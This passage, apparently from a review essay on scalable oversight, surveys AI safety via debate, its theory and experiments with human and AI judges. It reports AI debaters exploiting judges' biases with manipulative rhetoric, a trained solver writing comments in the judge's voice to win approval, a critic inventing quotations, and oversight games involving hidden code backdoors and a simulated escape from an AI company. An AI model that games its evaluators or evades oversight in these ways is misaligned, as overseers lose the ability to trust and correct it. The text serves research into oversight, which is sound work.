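The 44% comes from *EduPanel*. The calculation generously assumes that every caught error is corrected and that false alarms are harmless. The majority votes require 60 or 100 judgments instead of 20, which AI helpers could make practical.

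Redundancy reduces only independent errors. If every evaluator makes the same mistake on 2% of sub-judgments, the chance of getting all 20 right can't exceed 0.98²⁰, or 67%, however many evaluators there are. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and people can too. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read AI systems' responses and tried to tell whether the systems had followed instructions about how to work. Their majority vote recognized none of the 15 compliant responses. The text probably didn't contain the information they needed, in which case more readers wouldn't have helped.

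The 36% figure also assumes that the verdict is right only if every part is judged correctly. That fits a policy that must meet twenty separate requirements, but many judgments weigh considerations against each other. Suppose the better policy is the one that more of the twenty considerations favor, and fourteen favor policy A. With the same 5% error rate on each consideration, evaluators would fail to choose A only about 0.3% of the time.

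### Whether value judgments can be split

None of these experiments asked people to split up a moral or political judgment, so the assumption that people can do this remains largely untested. There is good reason to doubt it, because the weight of one consideration can depend on the others. A long wait for a liver normally counts in a patient's favor, but perhaps not if the patient waited because they turned down several good offers. An evaluator who sees only the waiting times will get this wrong, much as the model did with the invitation to dance.

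Consequences interact as well. Suppose one reform extends the liver score's horizon and another gives younger patients extra points. Either alone would correct a bias against the young and be worth +3, but together they overcorrect, and the result is worth −2. Evaluators who assess the reforms separately would approve both and expect +6. They could add subquestions about interactions, but twenty considerations form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. (Debate narrows the search differently, by letting two opposing AI systems choose which point the judge examines.)

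Someone also has to weigh the parts against each other. Splitting the transit question doesn't settle how much extra cost a safer design is worth, and it may not make the person's answer more stable. In the kidney experiments, people who weighed more features gave less stable answers.

Defenders of splitting can reply that it only has to help, not capture everything. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten helpers together do just 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. The trained model can also treat a question as a whole, since it doesn't have to copy the steps that produced its training data.

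A stronger reply is that most disagreements about policies depend on parts that people can check. The British health service could fix the liver score's cancer forecast without people agreeing on what a transplant is for. The evaluator who mistook a 0.4% annual risk for the total risk would change their verdict after a simple calculation.

This is convincing for those two cases, but the studies of splitting and critiques don't measure how common such cases are. In the kidney cases where people and language models disagreed, by contrast, the two sides already agreed about how responsible the patient was. Splitting that judgment would show exactly where they disagree, but they would still disagree about who gets the kidney.

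Researchers could test the assumption by having people judge pairs of liver rules both as a whole and in parts, showing them where the two verdicts conflict, and asking which one they stand by. If people usually chose the verdict built from the parts, that would suggest splitting improves value judgments by their own standards. If they usually chose the overall verdict, the parts probably left out something they cared about.

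## How debate is meant to help a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The opposing AI systems need only reach a single point that a person can decide, and the verdict on that point settles the question. By contrast, when someone splits a question into parts, people or copies of a model have to answer every part.

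### The game

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the one that gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser by the same amount.

Once training is over, developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer.

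Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins, even though nobody has mentioned the flights or the beaches. A debater who switches to a new suggestion, such as Hawaii, loses. Each debate therefore follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, Alice would have chosen a better path if one existed, so her loss is evidence that she would have lost on the other paths too.

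The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose only the debaters can see a photograph of a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice points to a green spot and says it is the cat's eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass. If he were right, there would be more green just above or below it, and Alice can reveal a pixel to the judge to show that there isn't. Bob has to make every new detail fit his false story, so Alice can refute him with one that doesn't. If the claim holds generally, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to find out whether it holds in any given setting.

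In the paper's small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4%. It is essential that neither debater could fake a pixel. As the paper points out, debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

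### The complexity result

A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program of this kind, H, and asked which problems it could decide with help. Alone, H can decide only problems it can solve itself. If one AI supplies a solution, H can also check solutions it couldn't have found, such as a school timetable with no clashes. With two debaters, Alice wins if

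there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(question, x₁, y₁, x₂, …) = yes

where the x's are Alice's statements and the y's are Bob's. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate reaches a class called PSPACE. This contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has some polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

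Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below a million, and that 41,538 of them are below 500,000. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which takes about 20 rounds. The judge only has to add and subtract the counts and test whether that last number is prime.

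The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without mistakes. It proves only that a suitable judge exists for each problem, whereas a real debate has to use the people available, who may have belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, but they don't know whether people reach it.

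### A debate about a dam

Suppose a town asks whether to build a dam upstream. Alice says yes, based on three claims that must all be true, and Bob chooses which one to dispute.

| Alice's claim | What the judge can check | Chance that the judge gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only 60 households live in the valley that the reservoir would flood | The register of residents | 2% |
| The river will still carry enough water in 2070 | Past records and the debaters' arithmetic | 30% |
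| Protecting 8,000 residents from floods justifies moving 60 households | What each group would gain and lose | 20% |

The percentages are invented, although 20% is the most that people departed from their own usual answers in the kidney experiments.

A person can settle the first claim. Bob may say the register leaves out tenants, and Alice may produce a second list that includes them, but the argument soon reaches a document the judge can read.

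The forecast is harder, because the judge can check whether Bob has quoted a climate projection correctly but not whether it will come true. The method used for the primes also works for a simulation in which each year follows exactly from the one before. Alice states the river's condition in 2050 and 2070, Bob says which stretch of years is wrong, and they narrow it down to one year. The method fails when chance plays a part. Alice could describe thirty wet years in a row, each plausible by itself, even though the chance of such a run is about one in 10²¹ if one year in five is wet. Bob could expose this by pointing to the average rainfall, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such errors can always be exposed this way, and they leave the problem open. They would have judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. This may be the most honest outcome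 for the river, but the town would still not know whether to build.

On the third claim, the debaters can establish what would happen to each group, but the judge must decide which matters more. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that people may answer more accurately when asked which option they prefer in light of a particular argument. But a debate follows one line of argument, and this judgment may depend on many. Alice could summarize them all and let Bob attack any part of the summary. According to Irving and colleagues, this works perfectly if the considerations simply add up, but may not otherwise.

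*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a fuzzy task as one with no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Judging the claim also fits this definition. A post with the same title says that debate may fail on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, if two engineers' reports rely on the same survey of the river, a judge who hears about them separately may count the survey twice.

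The judge is as likely to be wrong about the main question as about the claim on which the debate ends. Suppose all three claims are true, so the town should build the dam. If Bob disputed a claim at random, the judge would wrongly reject the dam about 17% of the time. But training teaches Bob to win, so he disputes the forecast and succeeds 30% of the time. If the dam is a bad idea only because 200 households live in the valley, Bob can point to the register and win 98% of the time. A debate's reliability therefore depends on which claims a debater can make decisive.

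The third claim has no ground truth, so a verdict on it can be wrong only in the sense that the judge would give a different one on reflection. Even a perfect debate would show only what follows from the judge's own view of how to weigh the two groups.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which gives a dishonest one another way to win. It can make an argument that both sides know contains an error, but neither can find it. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice, the dishonest debater, says that it is prime, divides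 the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which. He will probably guess wrong, and Alice can then divide the range he chose into ten more.

An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), guarantees that the correct side can win with limited computation. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, so they can no longer skip most of the argument tree.

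Prover-estimator debate keeps that ability by changing Bob's task:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is right.
2. Alice breaks the answer into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

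Alice earns points for correctly identifying the direction of Bob's errors, and earns more for larger errors. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can reject the whole answer and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, Bob is off by only 1 percentage point.

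The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on a correct argument by giving many of its parts slightly low probabilities. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the highest chance of error in any subclaim. Suppose two-thirds of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that a majority do. Overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an 8% chance of being wrong. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single error can overturn the majority, so ρ is 50. An argument with twenty steps that must all be right has a ρ of 20.

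An honest Alice can win if she has a stable enough argument and can answer its subclaims. A dishonest Alice loses on average to a Bob with comparable computing power, even if the argument is unstable. The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice has to use few of them. This protection against dishonesty also means that some correct answers lose because nobody can find a stable argument for them.

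*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim to dispute. Suppose Alice falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support the drug when most don't. Then at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supporting the drug don't support it. If Bob disputes one of them at random, he has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie, and eleven independent tries would raise that to about 96%. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the earlier protocol's guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average.

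Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, so that it can ask people questions but can't assume anything about how they reach their answers. They argue that people should distrust any argument that relies on many fuzzy judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong. That is sensible, but many value questions are hard because the considerations are nearly balanced. If one more displaced family would change the verdict on the dam, these protocols would reject even a correct case for building it.

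Both papers define human judgment as the final authority. For a value question, their theorems therefore guarantee that the answer follows from the judge's verdicts on simpler questions, but not that those verdicts are good.

### How much the judge has to read

People's time is expensive, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little of it a debate needs in theory. In their main method, cross-examination, Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, Alice's result for that step, and the two values that went into it:

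bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a computation with a million steps, this comes to about 23 bits. The paper proves that a number of bits of this order is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The number can't be much lower, since an answer that depends on n separate facts requires at least log₂(n) bits.

These results assume all-powerful debaters and a fixed, commonly known function that determines the right answer. Nobody has such a function for the dam. A debate might still quickly lead the judge to the question of whether flood protection justifies moving 60 households. The answer is one bit, but a conscientious judge might need months to reach it.

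### Mistakes that debaters can exploit

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by Irving, models the judge as giving partly random answers at the ends of the debate tree. Repeating a question enough times can deal with the randomness, but if people are systematically wrong, the rest of the procedure has to be safe despite their answers.

As in RLHF, training rewards the AI systems for exploiting judges' systematic errors. Suppose everyone in the town remembers a recent flood and overestimates the chance of another. Alice would learn to turn every debate toward flooding. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they argue that a good average record isn't enough, because judges must also handle the worst claims that debaters can lead them to. They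 also suggest that more diverse juries might do better.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the debaters, for example with word limits. It also warns that results for value judgments may differ from those for the tasks it tested. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that in 121 of 196 responses, people sided with a debater who used a biased argument.

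*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers a guarantee that allows for human error when a person questions a single AI. The guarantee depends on knowing how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The town could estimate both rates for the household count by testing people on registers with known answers. To estimate them for the claim that flood protection justifies moving the households, the town would first have to agree on what counts as a false claim.

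### Steering a judge with true statements

A debater can also influence a judge without saying anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many arguments can lead to the same correct verdict, so a debater can choose among them to serve another aim. Suppose the town should build the dam, and Alice could win by talking about either cheap electricity or deaths from flooding. If she always talks about the deaths, the verdict is the same, but the judge may become more willing to approve the next flood project.

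Holland and colleagues study a measurable version of this, the amount a debate reveals about something the judge didn't ask about. They use the protocol from doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice reports a probability at each step. If Bob challenges a report, the judge rules against Alice only when it is off by more than a set tolerance. Alice can therefore shade every report slightly in one direction with little risk of losing. The information this conveys grows with the square of the shading and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so many small deviations can add up. To limit this, Holland and colleagues have Bob check for deviations that persist over several rounds. This leaves Alice less room to shade her reports, but still some, and makes more work for the judge.

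Their analysis assumes that the correct verdict stays the same however the debater frames the question. With value judgments, framing can change the verdict itself, as in the experiment where people gambled with lives more than twice as often when the options were described as losses. Either debater might then win using only true statements, and the town wouldn't know which verdict to follow even if honesty were guaranteed.

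### Whether debaters can learn the right answers

Even if an honest debater can win, training may not produce one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models the training itself. Questions arrive one at a time, one debater predicts an answer, and the two debaters argue. They then see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. At the start, they know a range of ways the judge might decide, but not which one the judge actually uses.

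In some cases, opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, whereas debaters who cooperate to find out how the judge decides make only a fixed number of mistakes. This complicates the case for debate, which relies on opposition. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but worried that the debaters would collude on false statements that sound consistent.

A few wrong verdicts can also cause many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gets k rounds wrong. If d is 10 and the judge is wrong in 20 rounds out of 1,000, the learner would make roughly 200 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. The judge would be wrong 2% of the time, and the AI about 20% of the time. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, the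 error rate would approach 2% over time.

These are worst cases, and most problems may be easier. But the model assumes that every question has a true answer and that a judge who makes no mistakes would lead the debaters to it. If a judge favors the dam one week and opposes it the next, at least one of those verdicts must count as a mistake, and the theory gives no way to tell which.

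## Experiments on debate with human and AI judges

Experiments on debate before 2025 gave mixed results. According to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), short debates in 2022 did not make people more accurate on hard questions about long texts. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and more persuasive AI debaters made judges even more accurate. But Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that without a hidden passage, debate didn't consistently beat letting judges answer directly. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters passing on information the judge lacked.

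### The consultancy baseline

Many of these experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Experimenters usually assign the answer at random, so the consultant argues for a falsehood about half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this a weak baseline because judges who hear both sides would be expected to do better than judges who hear only the wrong side half the time.

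They also object to using the judge's accuracy as the measure of success. Suppose an AI chose which answer to defend and the judge always believed it. With a truthful AI, the judge would nearly always be right, but there would be no oversight. For training, the important question is whether the AI does better by telling the truth, which they measure like this:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

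Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the AI argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. A difference of zero means the AI gains nothing by being truthful. In a small test with 100 school mathematics questions and one AI judge, debate scored highest on this measure, and consultancy scored lower than letting the judge answer without hearing from the AI.

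### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 skeptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. Each method had 448 sessions.

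| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% | 10 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. Among mainstream judges, debate led consultancy by 15.2 points, about half of which arose because consultancy made those judges less accurate. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% were still right at the end, compared with 61% of skeptics. Debate's 4.7-point lead among skeptics wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). Nor was the difference between the two groups' leads (p = 0.13), so these results don't establish that debate works better for people with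 mainstream beliefs.

How debate compares with consultancy also depends on whether the measure is judges' accuracy or the advantage of arguing for the truth. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% of the others, so consultants won 84% of the time with the truth and 63% of the time with a falsehood, a 21-point advantage for honesty. In debate, the truthful side won 70% of the time and the other side 30%, a 40-point advantage. By this second measure, debate gives an AI about twice as much reason to be truthful as consultancy does.

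However, judges would have been more accurate with consultancy than with debate if the consultants had been right more than about 70% of the time and judges had responded to them in the same way. This is a realistic possibility, because when Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let a Claude model choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. Debate is more useful when nobody knows whether the AI is honest.

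People remained overconfident even after debates. Their confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). But since they were right 70% of the time after debates, they could have scored 0.21 by stating 70% confidence in every answer.

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates in the role of each participant, with the same demographic background and beliefs. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's persona, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. However, they gave the same verdict as the person they were playing only 66% of the time. The higher accuracy is an improvement for factual claims, but for value judgments, an AI judge that disagrees with the person a third of the time may be applying different values.

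### Starting from the wrong answer

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger experiment, with 507 human judgments about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers chose participants so that about half held a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither with access to a hidden document, argued about a specific claim in three turns of up to 100 words each. Most participants judged a single debate.

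Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028). With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. But the two groups started 10 points apart, which makes the gains hard to compare. Anything that led people to doubt their first answers and guess again would move accuracy from 41% toward 50%, so part of the gain may not reflect what the debaters argued. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, 53 of whom were right at the end. If all 92 had guessed at random, they would have done at least that well about one time in eleven. The evidence that debate helps is stronger when the researchers add people who read a debate before a group discussion, which brings final accuracy to 61.3%.

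The researchers also tested whether reading a debate on one claim improved people's accuracy on a related one. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the related claim afterward. The paper says that the benefit transfers, but the p-value is 1.0 after correction for the number of tests. This correction can raise a p-value to its maximum, so the result doesn't prove that there was no transfer. The 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy is 49% to 67%, which is compatible with both no benefit and a large one.

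### Panels of judges

Human accuracy in the study was highest when the researchers combined people's answers, using answers they had already collected rather than running a separate experiment. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterward. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (both p = 0.028). With weighted votes, one person who is 90% confident outvotes two who are 30% and 40% confident.

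This is roughly what we would expect if people made mistakes independently. A majority of three people who are each right 57.6% of the time would then be right 61% of the time. Weighting answers by confidence probably helped because confident people were more often right. Those who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked after reading the debate.

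AI judges gained much less from debate, and some got worse. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so the debaters had little to tell them. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy further, from 13% to 8%.

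Adding more AI judges didn't help either. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude had to agree on an answer, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority switched to the majority's answer somewhat more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed models from several companies, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the variety in models or in personas could explain the improvement.

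Panel members may disagree about a value judgment because they have different priorities, rather than because some of them have made errors. Weighting their answers by confidence would then give more influence to people who feel certain, which is hard to justify unless certainty is a sign of better judgment on value questions too.

### What rhetoric can do

The experiments on COVID-19 and scientific claims didn't reward debaters for finding weaknesses in the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested such weaknesses directly, with 369 people and four detective stories whose culprits were known. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both could use only facts from the story, which the judge hadn't read.

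The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques: emphasizing early information to anchor the judge, adding logical fallacies, adding jargon, or padding the text. They left the other side's words unchanged, and applied each technique to the truthful side in some debates and to the false side in others. Compared with debates without manipulation, verdicts moved toward the side with the rewritten arguments by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving a technique from one side to the other therefore changes the verdicts by about 17 points.

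The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding. None was statistically significant, which is consistent with the overall result because relatively few people saw each technique. The experiment therefore can't show which techniques work, or whether all of them do.

The researchers also selected the debates. They tested each manipulated version on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Ordinary jargon or padding would probably affect people less than these examples did. But training selects arguments in much the same way, by keeping those that work on the judge, so the selected debates may be a better guide to trained debaters than a random sample would be.

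Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a biased argument. They chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Spotting manipulation may protect people from it, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others. Paying attention to evidence may have helped them, or the evidence may have been clearer in some stories.

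Judges were also more accurate when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). That gap is larger than the effect of the rhetoric, but speaking order may not have caused it. The truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the two stories where it spoke first may just have been easier.

### Why debate can help and still be easy to manipulate

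These results are compatible because a debate can give people useful information and still leave them open to rhetoric. The COVID-19 and science experiments compared people's answers before and after a debate, while the detective experiment held the facts fixed and changed how one side presented them.

Suppose judges side with the truth 57.6% of the time when both debaters argue plainly. If manipulation shifts this by 8.6 points in favor of whichever debater uses it, a manipulative liar would lower the rate to 49%, and a manipulative truth-teller would raise it to about 66%. If both used the same techniques, the effects might cancel out. Debate would then still favor the truth, but training would also teach both debaters habits unrelated to the truth.

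The debaters' knowledge matters too. GPT-4o had scientific sources to cite in the COVID-19 debates, and Claude Opus 4.5 knew more than most people about obscure technologies. AI judges that already knew the answers had less to learn. In the detective debates, the judges depended on the debaters for all their facts, but both debaters had the same facts and each could interpret them in its own favor. Average accuracy was only about 50%.

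A dispute over how to weigh two groups' interests is more like the detective debates than the COVID-19 ones, because both sides may agree on all the facts. If so, presentation could influence the verdict more. This is a guess based on the structure of the tasks, since none of these experiments varied how much of a dispute was factual.

### When a critic gives the judge something to use

Before developers train an AI on a judge's verdicts, they can check whether debate makes the verdicts more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic puzzles. One AI proposed a solution, a second copy of it (the critic) said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree, so neither AI had to defend an answer it judged false. In the consultancy baseline, the first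 AI argued for its own solution without a critic.

Judges were scored with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well they identify incorrect ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no clear difference in the other two. Where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

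Two conditions separated the successful pairings from the failed ones: the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one failed pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the proposer. With a critic present, this fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could check both conditions before relying on debate.

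Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, judges who also read the rebuttals reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. For labeling answers that a judge can check, debate may therefore offer little beyond the simpler AI critiques OpenAI tested on summaries and code.

Neither condition is easy to meet in value judgments, because a critic has no agreed answer to recognize and a judge can't check a claim by running a program.

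### Training with debate

Better labels don't guarantee a better model, because the model can learn during training to exploit the errors that remain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports a direct test of this. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is a version of RLHF in which an AI judge replaces the human evaluators. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

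The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge.

1. The model writes a solution.
2. In the debate version, the same model, acting as a critic, argues that the solution is wrong.
3. The judge reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest. Training improves the model in both roles.

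The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the solver's solutions included comments written in the judge's voice. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

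The stability matters more than the two extra points because, if nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop there.

The critic didn't learn to review solutions honestly, though. The researchers' standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solution losing, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing long critiques that convinced the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and shortening its responses, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge, which suggests that rebuttals can matter in training even if they add little when a capable judge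 labels finished answers.

In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that it could learn to recognize correct solutions. Evidently, a model that recognizes correct solutions can still be poor at convincing a weak judge.

Wells and colleagues (2026) had less success, according to the same paper. They trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and found that accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The Google DeepMind researchers attribute the difference partly to their own problems being harder, which left their model more to learn.

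### How far a weaker judge can reach

Scalable oversight has to keep working as AI systems improve, so researchers want to know how its success depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system being overseen. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to beat a model whose goal is to avoid oversight. The games were debate, with the judge as overseer, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in computer code, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

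The researchers gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role in each game. Elo ratings predict who will win using the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. An overseer whose rating equals its opponent's wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. They then fitted lines showing how these ratings change with a model's general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes.

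In the main debate test, which used questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling the judge. This is encouraging, and it makes sense because a more capable liar also faces a more capable opponent. On another set of questions, more capable judges did almost no better.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the chance that oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each round easier but require more rounds, all of which must succeed. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chances of success were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the simulated escape. All four fall as the gap grows.

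Debate leads the other games mostly because of how it is scored. A judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games, so an estimate of 51.7% means the judge adds almost nothing at that gap. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because nobody ran the full chain of models. In addition, the players were following instructions to be deceptive rather than pursuing their own aims.

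The size of the gap may matter less than how good the judge is at the task. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics using AI judges and no debate. One mid-sized judge went from accepting 57% of a small model's answers to accepting 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A larger judge from the same family went from accepting 47% to only 58%, and accuracy didn't change.

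Wang also compared two pairs of models. The judge in the first pair had a larger lead over the model it was judging, but the judge in the second was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The model fooled the first judge 3.5 times sooner, whereas that judge should have lasted at least as long if the size of the lead were decisive. Across 12 combinations, better judges tended to be fooled less thoroughly, though there were too few combinations to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its lead. Nearly all the judges were also larger than the models they judged, while scalable oversight is meant for the opposite situation.

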